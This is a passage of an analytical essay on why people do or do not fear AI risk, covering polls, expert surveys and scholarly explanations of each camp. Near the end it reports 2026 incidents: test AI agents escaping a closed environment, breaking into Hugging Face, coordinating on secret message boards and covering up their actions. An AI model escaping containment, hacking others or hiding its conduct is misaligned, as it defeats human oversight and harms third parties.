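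The students' answers offered a test of the theory that people who work on AI persuade themselves it is good. On a five-point scale, they rated AI's benefit to society 0.82 points higher than the public did. But they rated the benefit of recommendation systems, which are very profitable for the industry, slightly lower than the public did. They were also younger, richer and less techno-skeptical than the public, and all three traits are associated with enthusiasm for AI. The researchers therefore called the evidence mixed.

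Although the students were enthusiastic about AI, their support for government regulation was almost identical to the public's. A later Pew Research Center survey of 1,013 AI experts, which O'Donovan and colleagues describe, also found that the experts were more optimistic than the public but that both groups wanted more regulation.

### Have the American parties drawn apart?

In 2021, older and more conservative Americans were more hesitant about using AI, except in predictive policing and weapons. They were also less supportive of government regulation of AI.

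By September 2026 the pattern looked different. *Poll Finds 64 Percent Of Americans Say AI Is Developing Too Fast* (Pointer, 2026) reports a poll by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC in which 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans thought AI was moving too fast, as did 70% of people under 30 and 60% of those aged 60 or over. Conservatives and older people may have become less worried than other groups, but the questions differed from those in the earlier surveys. A conservative can dislike using AI and still want the United States to develop it quickly.

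The table adds other results from the same month. Three come from the same poll of 2,140 adults, reported by the news agency Interfax. The last comes from a poll of more than 1,300 likely voters by Data for Progress, a progressive firm, described in Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause*. The Sanders/Casar bill would pause advanced AI development until a new regulator had set rules, and would permanently ban superintelligence.

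| View | Democrats | Republicans | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI is developing too fast | 76% | 54% | 22 points |
| Keeping AI under human control is very important | 86% | 82% | 4 points |
| Worried about lost jobs | 82% | 78% | 4 points |
| Worried about losing the AI race to other countries | 36% | 63% | 27 points |
| Supports the bill to pause AI | 72% | 63% | 9 points |

Party makes the most difference on how fast to develop AI and on the race with other countries, and hardly any on whether people should stay in control. There is little room for a gap when more than 80% of both parties agree with a statement. Still, the results suggest that party affects what people would give up for safety more than whether they want it. A Republican who fears that China will develop advanced AI first has a reason to accept faster development, even without believing that AI is harmless.

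These findings don't show that the parties have moved apart since the White House began attacking "doomers". The 22-point gap may predate the attacks, and a pollster would have to ask the same question before and after them to detect a change.

Comparing different polls can easily produce a false trend. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) cites a YouGov survey from October 2025 in which 53% of 1,770 adults thought it somewhat or very likely that AI would destroy humanity. 72news' *Опрос Politico показал опасения американцев перед искусственным интеллектом* reports a Politico poll from September 2026 in which 17% of Americans thought this almost certain, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one. The 63% total looks like a rise of ten points in a year, but someone who puts the chance at 10% might call it a moderate risk without calling it likely.

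Since March 2026, Reuters and Ipsos have tracked the share of Americans who think AI is bad for society. It reached 39% in September, the highest so far, up from 36% in August, according to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*. A three-point change in a sample of 1,277 could be chance. The attacks had not calmed the public as a whole, though in the same weeks people were also hearing about runaway AI agents and Jacob Coxon's resignation.

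Trump's voters had not all followed him. The Ukrainian site Irtafax reports that, in the Politico poll, 44% of them wanted to pause development of the most powerful models and 40% wanted it to continue. Almost half thought the United States should keep its lead over other countries even if that meant taking risks.

The 44% is much lower than the 63% of Republicans who supported the pause bill. Politico's respondents had to choose between less risk and more benefit, while Data for Progress described a plan with a regulator and an end point. The difference in wording may therefore have changed Republicans' answers by about as much as Republicans and Democrats differed in the poll on speed.

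Politico polled Britain, Canada, France, Germany and Spain as well as the United States. About half the adults in each of the six countries favoured a pause, according to Digi24's *Panica legată de Inteligența Artificială se răspândește la nivel global*, and party differences were sharper in the United States than elsewhere. If conservative values alone made people play down the danger, we would expect a similar gap in Europe. The American gap may be due more to American politicians and the rivalry with China.

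### What researchers worry about most

In the summer of 2024, O'Donovan and colleagues at University College London wrote to 99,516 people who had written AI papers. Their survey, published in March 2026, used 4,260 replies. Of these respondents, 3,718 answered the question "What one thing most worries you about AI?" in their own words. Only 3.4% named existential risk, fewer than named malicious use (10.6%), misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) or jobs (7.1%). The team concluded that researchers tend to regard AI as a normal technology.

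The 3.4% depends on how the team sorted the answers into 51 categories. It separated existential risk from "alignment and control" (4.0%), "advanced AI" (2.0%), "safety" (1.6%) and "disempowerment" (1.0%). For example, it put "AGI is approaching but we are not ready in terms of safety" under "safety." Together the five categories come to 12%, or somewhat less, because an answer could belong to more than one. That is up to four times the 3% in the paper's abstract, but still less than the nearly 25% for the four categories about people using AI badly.

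Beliefs about AGI predicted these worries. Of the researchers, 51% agreed that AGI is inevitable and 24% disagreed. Among believers, 5% worried most about existential risk or alignment, compared with 1% of non-believers. Only 2% of believers worried most about hype, compared with 10% of non-believers.

Researchers who thought AGI was coming were also much more likely to want AI developed as quickly as possible. The belief is therefore associated with fear in some researchers and eagerness for faster development in others.

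Researchers at companies agreed more often than others that the public worries too much about AI's risks. People whose salaries depend on AI products have an interest in thinking so. But company researchers were no less likely than others to say that most people do not understand the potential risks. They were also more likely to worry about jobs (9%, compared with 7% at universities), a concern that does not make their employers look good.

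According to O'Donovan and colleagues' summary, Bao, Calice and Brossard (2025) sorted 2,352 AI scientists by how much risk and benefit each saw in AI. The largest group, 41%, saw a lot of both, compared with 21% of the public. Another 21% of the scientists were simply positive. When people talk of two camps, they can easily overlook the scientists who expect both great good and great harm.

Bao and colleagues also asked whether political ideology, deference to scientific authority and news habits were associated with these views. The London summary gives no result for ideology, so it doesn't show whether scientists' views differ by politics as voters' do. An effect of ideology could easily be mistaken for an effect of expertise. The Georgia Tech students, for example, were about half a point more liberal than the public on a five-point scale.

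### What probability researchers give

Katja Grace of the research organisation AI Impacts has led four surveys of AI researchers since 2016, and defends their methods in AI Impacts' *FAQ*. Respondents estimate how likely AI is to cause human extinction or a similarly lasting and severe loss of human power. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), by Grace and her colleagues, reports the 2023 survey, in which 2,778 researchers answered at least part of the questionnaire.

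Each researcher saw one of three versions of the question, chosen at random. The median answer was 5% for the general version, 5% for a version limited to the next 100 years, and 10% for a version about people failing to control advanced AI. Failing to control AI is only one of the ways in which AI could destroy humanity, so it cannot be more probable than all the ways together. As a group, the researchers committed the conjunction fallacy, the mistake people make in the problem about Linda the bank teller.

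The fourth survey, which Alexander cites, dates from December 2024, but AI Impacts published it only in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), the median answer to the general question was now 10% and the mean was 18.3%, raised by a minority who gave very high figures. Hanania notes in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* that a quarter of researchers gave 1% or less and a quarter gave 25% or more, and he concludes that the field "can't agree on anything".

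The median doubled in a year, but this may reflect only a modest shift. People tend to answer in round numbers, so a median can jump from 5% to 10% when a small share of them change their minds. Felton (2024), in *Many Artificial Intelligence Researchers Think There's A Chance AI Could Destroy Humanity*, quotes the 2023 results, in which between 41% and 51% of respondents, depending on the wording, put the chance at about 10% or more. In the fourth survey, with the three versions combined, the figure was 51%.

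The wording of a question can greatly affect the answers. In the fourth survey, researchers thought there was an even chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. Asked when every occupation could be automated, they gave 2098, which is 56 years later, although the two events are nearly the same.

### Priority, belief and the quarrel over framing

The London survey seems to show that hardly any researchers are concerned about AI risk, while the AI Impacts surveys seem to show that about half are. Both results can be true, because a researcher who thinks there is a 10% chance of catastrophe and a 95% chance that criminals will misuse AI next year might name misuse as the greater worry.

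Concern about AI risk combines two views, that the danger is serious and that it deserves priority now. AI Impacts asks only about the first. The London team's question is closer to the second, but it is stricter than concern requires, because a person can give priority to more than one danger. Neither survey counts the people who hold both views.

In October 2026, the publication Cybernews ran a small poll of 103 researchers. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026), most saw the main dangers in how people use AI. But 64% also thought it at least somewhat plausible that self-improving AI would be a major risk to humanity within five years, and nearly 40% wanted the most advanced systems developed more slowly.

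Studies also use different thresholds for what counts as a disaster, as two other expert surveys show. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), experts considered 24 kinds of risk in a Delphi study, which questions a panel in several rounds. The other survey is the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026).

| What the researchers asked | Who answered | Result |
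|---|---|---|
| The one thing that worries you most | 3,718 AI researchers, 2024 | 3.4% named existential risk |
| Chance of extinction or similar disempowerment | 1,489 AI researchers, late 2024 | 51% gave at least 10% |
| Chance, within five years, of harm such as a million deaths or a loss of $100 billion | 272 experts | At least 10% for 18 of 24 kinds of risk |
| Chance, by 2050, of an AI event that kills 50 people or costs $100 billion | Expert panel, 2026 | Median of 62% |

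The last two results are hard to reconcile. If the 18 risks were independent and each had a 10% chance of happening within five years, the chance of at least one happening would be about 85%. The second panel gave 62%, even with a lower threshold and a period of more than 20 years. Either the 18 risks overlap a great deal, or the Delphi experts were much more pessimistic than the second panel.

Each team criticizes the other's framing. O'Donovan and colleagues point out that AI Impacts focuses on existential risk. They object to asking researchers for forecasts as if they had special access to the future, because this hides the researchers' uncertainty. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* similarly criticizes the extinction question, and discusses the survey alongside effective altruism.

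Grace, writing before the 2026 version of the London paper appeared, replied that the London survey had the weaker method. She put its response rate at 4%, compared with 15% for her 2023 AI Impacts survey. But the 4% counts only the replies the London team used, while her 15% counts everyone who entered any answer. The fair comparison is with the 7.6% the London team reports, which counts everyone who began the survey. AI Impacts still had the higher rate in 2023, but only 10% of those it invited replied to its fourth survey.

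She also responds to the suspicion that worried people were more likely to take part. The 2023 invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", and most respondents received about $50. The best evidence against the suspicion is that researchers who had given little or no thought to machines smarter than people also gave a median of 5%, so members of the AI safety community cannot have produced that result by themselves.

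People who have barely thought about a question may write 5% to mean "unlikely, but who knows". In a study that Grace cites, a group gave extinction probabilities nearly a million times lower after reading examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and answering in the form "1 in X". A fall of that size would turn 5% into about 1 in 20 million. Grace replies that someone who thought the chance tiny would have typed 0 or 1, not 5, and that this effect has appeared only once. Her reply is fair, but it doesn't make the exact figure reliable, and she herself calls the forecasts inconsistent and unreliable.

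Her critics reasonably consider who runs the survey, since people who fear extinction are likely to think of asking about it. The London team's background also matters. Its members study science and technology from a social point of view, and they argue in the paper that AI safety neglects immediate harms in favour of speculative ones. They chose a question that makes concern about extinction easy to miss.

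Grace denies that her team shapes results to please funders, arguing that money for such work has been easy to find. This is a weak defence, because money would also be easy to find if funders liked the results. The published question wording and the randomly assigned versions are better protection, because outsiders can check them.

### How strong the predictors are

In a large sample, even a small difference can be statistically significant, because it is unlikely to be due to chance. Researchers who think AGI is inevitable were five times as likely to name existential risk or alignment as those who don't, though only 5% of them did so.

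The table ranks the predictors by how much of the variation in people's answers they account for. The figure for the four values comes from the published models. The others are rough calculations from the published percentages, made as if the compared groups were equal in size.

| Predictor | What it predicts | Difference | Share of variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four cultural values together | Thinking AI benefits society | — | 15% |
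| Party | Worry about losing the AI race | 63% and 36% | 7% |
| Party | Thinking AI is developing too fast | 76% and 54% | 5% |
| Belief that AGI is inevitable | Naming hype as the greatest worry | 2% and 10% | 3% |
| Belief that AGI is inevitable | Naming existential risk or alignment | 5% and 1% | 1% |
| Age, under 30 or at least 60 | Thinking AI is developing too fast | 70% and 60% | 1% |
| Party | Support for the bill to pause AI | 72% and 63% | 1% |
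| Working for a company | Naming hype as the greatest worry | 7% and 4% | Under 1% |

The order is approximate because the rows cover different people and different questions. Few people give a rare answer such as existential risk, so there is little variation to explain and a predictor of it will look weak on this measure. The 15% is for the four values combined, one of which overlaps with the attitude itself. In Field's survey, familiarity with a key safety concept explained about as much of the variation in skepticism as party explains in people's views on speed.

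Party is a more plausible cause than belief in AGI, because most adults chose a party long before they had an opinion on AI. But party could still be a proxy for another cause, such as religion or where people live. Belief in AGI could have come before or after worry about AI. A researcher may fear AI because she thinks AGI is inevitable, or she may have come to think it inevitable while reading about the danger.

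The analysis of values has the same weakness. O'Shaughnessy and colleagues assumed that values shape attitudes to AI and not the reverse, which was reasonable in 2021, when most people had thought little about AI. They acknowledge that models with other assumptions could fit the same data. The assumption is less reasonable now, because a year of news about AI agents may have frightened some people into techno-skepticism.

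## Which camp scholars study

Pollsters ask both camps the same questions, but writers who try to explain people's views on AI risk usually look at only one camp. People who fear AI have written most explanations of skepticism, and critics of that fear have written most explanations of concern. A few writers cover both camps, but they seldom use the same kind of cause for each.

### How the concerned explain skeptics

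*AI Risk Skepticism* (Yampolskiy, 2021) catalogs the objections to worrying about AI and the kinds of people who raise them. Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, thinks superintelligent AI could end humanity. In his view, some skeptics have no training in the subject, and others have not read the literature or know only its weaker arguments. He says members of skeptics' societies doubt things by profession. He also says people in the industry have a conflict of interest, and quotes the novelist Upton Sinclair's remark that it is hard to get a man to understand something if his salary depends on his not understanding it. His discussion of causes doesn't mention that safety researchers have salaries too.

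He has some evidence for one motive. After a paper on AI designed to do harm was published, senior researchers expressed worry that such work could hurt funding for AI research. So at least a few people had the wish to protect the field that Baum suspected. This doesn't show whether those researchers thought the danger was real.

Yampolskiy adapts definitions of climate change denial to define "AI risk denial" as dismissing or doubting the scientific consensus on AI risk without good grounds. He reserves "denial" mainly for people who deny the dangers of existing systems, and thinks "skepticism" is fairer for doubts about superintelligence, because nobody can test a system that doesn't exist. But the consensus he means is chiefly that of the AI safety community, whose members chose to study the danger. He treats their agreement as science, yet when skeptics reply that most AI researchers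 are not worried, he lists the reply among the "biased objections".

*AI Risk Skepticism* (Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy, 2023), a longer survey with the same main title, draws the line in a different place. It defines "denialists" as people who dismiss the idea that AI is dangerous or say that its benefits far outweigh its risks, and "skeptics" as people who accept some danger but doubt how large it is and want more research. By this definition, every industry optimist is a denialist, including one who has read the arguments carefully and found a mistake in them.

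The survey sorts objections "by the type of mistaken thinking involved", under headings such as "Crux of Time Illusion", but it also answers them. For example, it responds to the claim that superintelligence is too far off to worry about by saying that safety measures may take even longer to develop. In the introduction, the authors promise to "implicitly reveal the motivations of these critics", but they later say that they cannot in good faith judge whether any skeptic has a hidden motive. They respond to the charge that safety research is a scheme to collect money by arguing that, even if the problem turned out to be easy and all the safety researchers lost their jobs, humanity would be better off for having checked. That is a reason to fund the research, but it doesn't show that funding has no effect on what researchers believe.

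### How critics explain the concerned

Critics of AI risk concern have their own diagnostic words. *The AI Technopanic and Its Effects* (Weiss-Blatt, Thierer and Barkley, 2024) describes warnings about AI as a "technopanic", which it defines as an intense response by the public, politicians and academics to a new technology. An intense response to a real danger would also fit this definition, and only the word "panic" implies that the response is excessive. Thierer works for the R Street Institute and Barkley for the Abundance Institute.

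Westerstrand, Westerstrand and Koskinen (2024), in *Talking existential risk into being*, begin with hype about both the opportunities and the risks of AI, then single out the argument about existential risk for analysis. Grba (2025), in *Insidious Imaginaries*, looks at bold claims about AI more broadly and attributes them to vague theories, the worldviews of the people making them, and the temptation to profit from the turmoil. These causes could explain promises of utopia as well as warnings of extinction, but they don't explain why a research skeptic declines to make any bold claim.

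Such explanations also reach the public quickly. Within days of the Future of Life Institute's 2023 letter asking AI laboratories to pause for six months, Popular Science's *There’s a glaring issue with the AI moratorium letter* reported that some of the letter's backers subscribed to longtermism.

### Galanos and Marres

Vassilis Galanos, a sociologist of technology, comes closest to explaining both camps in the same way. *Exploring expanding expertise* (Galanos, 2019) follows public warnings about AI between 2014 and 2018 and traces their influence on policy documents in the EU, Britain and the United States. Many of the warnings came from famous scientists and entrepreneurs whose knowledge of AI was questionable. Galanos calls them "expanding experts", because they carried the authority they earned in one field into another, and recommends that policymakers consult AI experts.

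This alone explains only concern. But Yampolskiy makes the same complaint about skeptics, objecting that people take seriously the AI safety opinions of psychologists, web developers and "professional atheists". Famous outsiders have spoken on both sides, so their fame cannot explain why one side is afraid and the other is calm.

The two writers also disagree about who the experts are. Galanos means people who know AI. Yampolskiy thinks that many of those people have the wrong expertise, and compares them to an authority on cement, who need not know where to put a building's emergency exits. Whether the experts are safety researchers or AI researchers in general, they are subject to the causes that the other group suspects, because safety research attracts people who are already worried and many AI researchers have careers that depend on the technology.

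A later talk by Galanos, *The Social Construction of AI as Existential Risk*, also covers skeptics. It starts from the idea that social groups compete to define what a technology is and what its problems are. Researchers in symbolic AI, who program machines with explicit rules and logic, remember the AI winters. They have often criticized talk of existential risk, and they dismiss neural networks as "advanced statistics". Neural network researchers once avoided the label "AI", partly because they feared raising unrealistic expectations, but took it up again after their methods succeeded. Galanos presents Hinton's return to the label and his warnings in the media as part of that change.

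Following the symmetry requirement, this account treats rivalry, reputation and expectations as possible causes of both concern and skepticism. The rivalry between symbolic AI and neural networks may help explain why some symbolic AI researchers are skeptical, but not why Hinton and LeCun disagree, since both belong to the winning neural network school.

Noortje Marres, a sociologist at the University of Warwick, and her colleagues take another route and study the disputes themselves. Their project asked British experts in 2021 which AI controversies of the past decade mattered most, then chose five for closer study. According to Shaping AI's *Shifting AI controversies* (2023), they were about:

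- software that American courts used to predict reoffending
- the sharing of British patients' data with the AI company DeepMind
- a neural network that was supposed to detect sexual orientation from photographs
- the harms of large language models
- whether machine learning can lead to AGI

For each dispute, the team collected Twitter posts and recorded the topics, the participants and the pattern of replies. In March 2023, about 35 experts from science, government, industry, activism and the arts met in London to judge the quality of each dispute, considering who took part and whether it addressed the important issues.

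This method doesn't require anyone to decide which side is right. It shows who argued and about what, but doesn't explain why they believed what they said. None of the five disputes was about catastrophe, though the one about AGI came closest. Marres also co-edited a special issue of the journal *Big Data & Society* on AI controversies, and none of the ten titles listed in Human-IST's *New publication and special issue on the controversiality of AI* (2025) refers to extinction or existential risk.

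The team has sympathies too. In 2023 Shaping AI complained that a narrow range of industry voices dominated the debate. Its example was the pause letter, although Bengio and other academics had also signed it. In *A tale of two controversies*, Poletti, Marres and colleagues (2026) compare older disputes over particular systems with the diffuse controversy about generative AI. They think the older kind is better for democracy because it involves people with a specific stake in how others use the technology. Everyone has the same stake in a dispute about human extinction, so it would do badly by that standard however good the arguments were.

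### An audit of twelve accounts

The table shows whether each account explains the other camp by the same kind of cause.

| Account | Year | Camp explained | Cause offered | Same kind of cause for the other camp? | Author's own position |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baum | 2018 | Skeptics | Profit and a field's reputation | Partly: companies may also voice concern to look responsible | Runs an institute on global catastrophes, but took no side on the doubts |
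| Galanos | 2019 | Concerned | Prestige from other fields | No | Wants AI experts in policymaking |
| Yampolskiy | 2021 | Skeptics | Ignorance, wrong expertise, interest, bias | Only in an aside about non-experts on "either side" | Fears catastrophe |
| Schneier and Sanders | 2023 | All factions | Attachment to inventions, community, money, insight | Partly: the cause changes with the faction | Agree with the reformers |
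| Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy | 2023 | Skeptics | Mistaken thinking | No | Fear catastrophe |
| Gebru and Torres | 2024 | People racing to build AGI, including some who fear it | Ideology descended from eugenics | Partly: it covers the eager and the fearful, but not other skeptics | Present-harm critics, though Torres also fears extinction |
| Ahmed and colleagues | 2024 | Concerned | Community culture | No | Outside the community |
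| Weiss-Blatt and colleagues | 2024 | Concerned | Technopanic | No | Critics of alarm about AI |
| Field | 2025 | Mainly skeptics | Unfamiliarity with AI safety | Partly: he measured the concerned group's knowledge of machine learning but drew no conclusion | Took funding from an AI safety fellowship |
| Thelot | 2026 | Concerned | Repressed religious anxiety | No | Doubts the warnings are useful for policy |
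| Kayser-Bril | 2026 | Companies that voice concern | Profit | No | Puts present harms first |
| Galanos, in the talk | Undated | Both | Rivalry, reputation and expectations | Yes | Wants to include people whom the debate leaves out |

Four of the twelve accounts explain skepticism about AI risk, and all four come from people who study catastrophic risk or took funding from the AI safety field. Six explain concern, and Torres is the only author in that group who has voiced a fear of extinction. Only Galanos's talk explains both camps by the same kind of cause.

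The twelve accounts in the table are a selection, and all of them name a cause. A writer who thought that a group had simply read the evidence correctly would have no reason to write such an account, so the table can't show how common one-sided explanations are among everything scholars have published. Some obvious additions would fit the pattern, such as Ng's letter on the psychology of alarm and Conitzer and Russell's chapter on academics' caution. Bengio's account would not, because he explained his own former calm and then said that biases probably still affect him.

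### Why scholars look at one camp at a time

People concerned about AI risk are easier to study than skeptics. They are a fairly small group with named institutes, and they argue on public forums, so Ahmed and colleagues could read much of what they needed online. Nobody keeps a list of skeptics, or even of AI researchers, so O'Donovan and colleagues had to collect the names of 165,226 authors from 43,325 papers before sending out their survey. Most skeptics have never written down why they are not worried, and many may not have thought about it.

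People also tend to look for explanations of what surprises them. A sociologist who has never met anyone who expects human extinction will find that belief strange and will not think of calm as a belief. Someone who works at a safety institute may see it the other way around. But it is no longer obvious which view is unusual. In the latest AI Impacts survey, about half of the researchers gave at least a 10% chance of extinction or a similar disaster, so calm and concern both need explaining.

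Company secrecy limits research on industry optimists. A scholar can attend a public conference on AI safety more easily than a meeting where executives decide how to talk about danger. More than three-quarters of the respondents to O'Donovan and colleagues' survey worked in universities or research organisations, and the team expects AI researchers to become harder to reach as companies take over the field. Studies of executives therefore rely heavily on their public statements, which are weak evidence of what they believe.

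These obstacles would not make writers favour their own side, but the table suggests that sympathy also affects which camp they study. Yampolskiy says openly that one of his aims is to find ways of reducing skepticism among AI researchers, so he has little reason to ask what made the safety researchers worried.

### Laudan's principle

Larry Laudan's rule, which he called the arationality assumption in 1977, leaves to sociologists only the beliefs that good reasons cannot explain. It would justify studying only one camp, and it makes sense when a belief's merits are clear. A student's belief that there are infinitely many prime numbers needs no social explanation if she followed the proof, but if she mistakenly believes that 91 is prime, it is worth asking who taught her.

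It is not clear which camp in the AI dispute is right, so each can apply the rule to the other. The classification of skeptics by their "mistaken thinking" is one example, and Thelot's use of repressed anxiety is another.

Another difficulty is that Laudan's rule depends on whether a person had good reasons for a belief, and people can have good reasons for a false one. Hinton and LeCun may both have reasoned well from different experience. Sociologists following the rule would then study neither of them, though their disagreement would still need explaining. Reasons may also explain only part of a belief. If the evidence available to everyone justified a 10% chance of catastrophe, good reasons could explain why one person says 10%, but not why another says 99.5% and a third says zero. Something else would have to explain how far those two estimates are from 10%, and an investigator should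 look for it in both cases.

### The certainty trough

In *The Certainty Trough*, the sociologist Donald MacKenzie (1998) offered a theory of how closeness to a technology affects people's trust in it, which could apply to both camps. His research on the guidance systems of ballistic missiles suggested that the engineers who produce the accuracy figures are fairly uncertain, because they know how many assumptions went into them. Officials who are committed to the missile and use the figures, but did not produce them, are the most certain. People further away, who distrust the institution or favour a different weapon, are also uncertain. A graph of uncertainty against distance therefore has a dip in the middle, which is the trough.

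For AI, the theory predicts that people who train and test the systems will be less certain than those who rely on their work. Investors, executives and campaigners would be the most likely to feel certain. The theory doesn't predict whether they will expect paradise, safety or doom, so it could help explain why Andreessen and some campaigners against AI are equally confident, but not why they expect opposite things.

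The individual cases are mixed. Prakash Narayanan, who came from finance and puts the chance of doom at "literally zero", fits the theory well. LeCun does not, because he has spent his career building neural networks and is sure that the danger is remote. Yudkowsky's 99.5% fits only if closeness means building the systems, since he is among the closest people if it means studying how to control them.

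Lahsen found a similar problem by interviewing climate modelers and spending time among them. Several groups contribute to a climate model, so it was hard to separate the producers of knowledge from its users. The modelers were also sometimes worse than other scientists at seeing their models' faults. The same may be true of AI companies, where one team trains a model and another tests it. The testers are further from the training but may see more clearly what can go wrong.

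O'Donovan and colleagues say their survey supports a related idea, that "distance lends enchantment" and the researchers closest to AI are more uncertain. Their published results don't establish this. Researchers named many different worries, but people can disagree while each is sure of their own answer. The comparison between universities and companies doesn't clearly separate researchers by how close they are to AI, because both employ people who build AI systems. The comparison with the British public found that 9% of researchers and 28% of the public think AI's risks outweigh its benefits, which shows a difference in optimism rather than certainty.

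The team could look for the trough in its existing data. It asked people how much their jobs involve AI, and 75% answered "mostly", while 4.7%, or about 200 people, answered "slightly". It also asked whether AGI is inevitable, and a quarter of all respondents neither agreed nor disagreed. If the theory holds, people who work mostly on AI should have chosen that middle answer more often than those who work on it slightly. With 200 people in the smaller group, the team could probably detect a difference of about nine percentage points. The middle answer is a crude measure, though, because it can also mean that someone doesn't care.

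It would be better to ask people for the lowest and highest chance of catastrophe they consider reasonable, and to record separately how much they work on building AI and on its safety. The trough predicts wide ranges among the people who do the work and narrow ones among those who depend on it. The sample would have to include people who never speak in public. In *Creating certainty where there is none*, Garibay-Petersen, Lorimer and Menzat examine the claims of influential technology commentators, but people who hedge every statement seldom become influential. These commentators' confidence may come from how the media choose speakers rather than from their distance from the technology.

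## One dispute explained for both camps

Between July and November 2026, people in each camp offered explanations for the other camp's views within days of every new event. Most attributed those views to money, party or community, and most looked for these causes only among their opponents. The four tests apply equally to both camps.

### From the break-in to the refusals

In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from a closed environment and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for other developers. OpenAI acknowledged this on 21 July and later brought in outside investigators. In late August, METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, published a 91-page report. According to The Nation's *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers*, some 1,200 agents had coordinated on secret message boards and tried to cover up what they did. Anthropic and Meta also disclosed that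 their agents had hacked other companies.

On 28 July, employees of the leading American AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the government to help slow the automation of AI research. Anthropic co-founder Clark counted about 1,337 signatories. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September. He had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic researching pretraining, the first large stage of training a model. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* that he accused both companies of racing towards superintelligence. Four days later, Dario Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, and Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind quickly endorsed it.

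Trump called in to a Los Angeles conference on Jensen Huang's phone and said that the robots would not be taking over. He also compared the warnings to claims of Russian election interference, according to the Free Press Journal. Mark Zuckerberg implied that the industry did not need to slow down together, and said Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026). China rejected Amodei's call too, according to a news report that Shapira lists in *Trump and the AI Safety Vibe Shift, With Robert Wright*.

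Some researchers were also unmoved. Ben Goertzel, who has worked on AGI for decades, dismissed the story of Coxon's resignation as a publicity campaign. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus had already argued in *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity* that forecasts of imminent AGI were badly wrong and gave AI companies free publicity.

### How people explained the alarm

The Stanford Review, a conservative student newspaper, made the most detailed case that effective altruists had planned the alarm, based partly on personal and financial ties. Two nonprofits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, gave the employees' letter organisational support. The newspaper links Guidelight's leaders to effective altruism through past jobs and donations, and Encode through its funders. METR's founder started an effective altruism society in Exeter in 2015. The article also lists forum accounts,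 a former housemate and one researcher's ex-girlfriend.

The rest of the evidence is about timing and Coxon's connections. The Wall Street Journal published an interview with him 18 minutes before he posted his announcement on X. His account was less than a week old and had no followers, but three prominent AI safety advocates reposted the announcement within 15 minutes. Townhall's *The Story Behind the Resignation of an Anthropic AI Researcher* (2026) adds that in 2022 Coxon received a $20,000 scholarship from Good Ventures, Dustin Moskovitz's foundation. When an interviewer asked whether he had worked with any third parties on coming forward, he said "Not at all". But Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the three advocates, has acknowledged counselling him before he resigned.

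This is good evidence that Coxon planned his announcement and had some help. But the planning doesn't explain why he holds his belief, and it may not explain why so many people listened. His thread reached 175 million views. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* that a similar warning by Jan Leike, formerly of OpenAI, reached 6.1 million, and one by Mrinank Sharma, formerly of Anthropic, about one million. If the network could produce an enormous audience at will, it would probably have done so for them.

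Money does buy some attention. The Philadelphia Inquirer reported in April that the videos on the YouTube channel of ControlAI, a British safety group, had received just over 8,000 views in total in 2025 and 2026, while one video the group paid a popular creator to make received 1.6 million. Such campaigns may have prepared people to listen to Coxon. Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, compares earlier warnings to matches struck on damp ground. He thinks the Hugging Face attack and a mathematical breakthrough by OpenAI had made people more receptive by September.

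The Stanford Review also traces the ties of organisers and investigators but not of signatories, and it doesn't report how many employees with the same ties declined to sign. Its method would connect the newspaper to the other side, because Peter Thiel co-founded both the Stanford Review and Palantir, whose chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, blames effective altruism for the alarm. That connection doesn't show that the students believe what they wrote because of Thiel, just as a student society in Exeter doesn't show why METR's founder worries about AI.

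PJ Media's *The Birth of a Panic* (2026) extends the theory much further. It quotes a physicist who thinks nearly every recent moral panic was "a politically funded operation", and its own examples of hysteria include global warming, COVID and AI. Because this explanation applies as easily to a pandemic as to a rumour, it can't help anyone decide which warnings to believe.

Present-harm critics blamed the companies. The Japanese columnist yomoyomo (2026), in *AI破滅論と『終末ファシズム』、そしてアポカロプティミストとして生きること*, suspects that Amodei wants regulation to keep out newer competitors, and that the other executives' agreement amounts to an American cartel. The column also quotes Timnit Gebru, who says that when a bridge falls down, people ask who built it so badly, not why the bridge decided to collapse. Bode (2026), in *AI Doomsday Panic Is Completely Out Of Control*, argues that the press's obsession with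 doomsday hides the failure of American regulators. Gebru could be right about who is responsible, and Bode about what the press neglects, even if every executive were sincere.

The marketing theory doesn't explain why Coxon accused Anthropic of recklessness while it was preparing to sell shares. He told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he had left two months before any of his Anthropic equity vested, so he had nothing to gain from raising the company's value.

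Self-interest is harder to rule out in Amodei's case. In a documentary that yomoyomo describes, he said that AI was a train that would not stop and would run over anyone who stood in front of it. In September he asked for AI development to slow down. He had a reason to promote AI on both occasions, so that reason alone cannot explain the change. Anthropic's approaching stock market listing might explain it, and so might a summer of break-ins. One way to judge his sincerity is to see whether Anthropic gives anything up. The commentator Masayuki Hatta, whom yomoyomo quotes, could not confirm any specific action by the company after the essay.

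### How people explained the refusal

Johnston (2026), in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, applies the campaign theory to the other camp. He argues that industry insiders and political groups promoted the attacks on people who warn about AI, including tabloid articles that look planted. He concedes that safety groups are well funded too.

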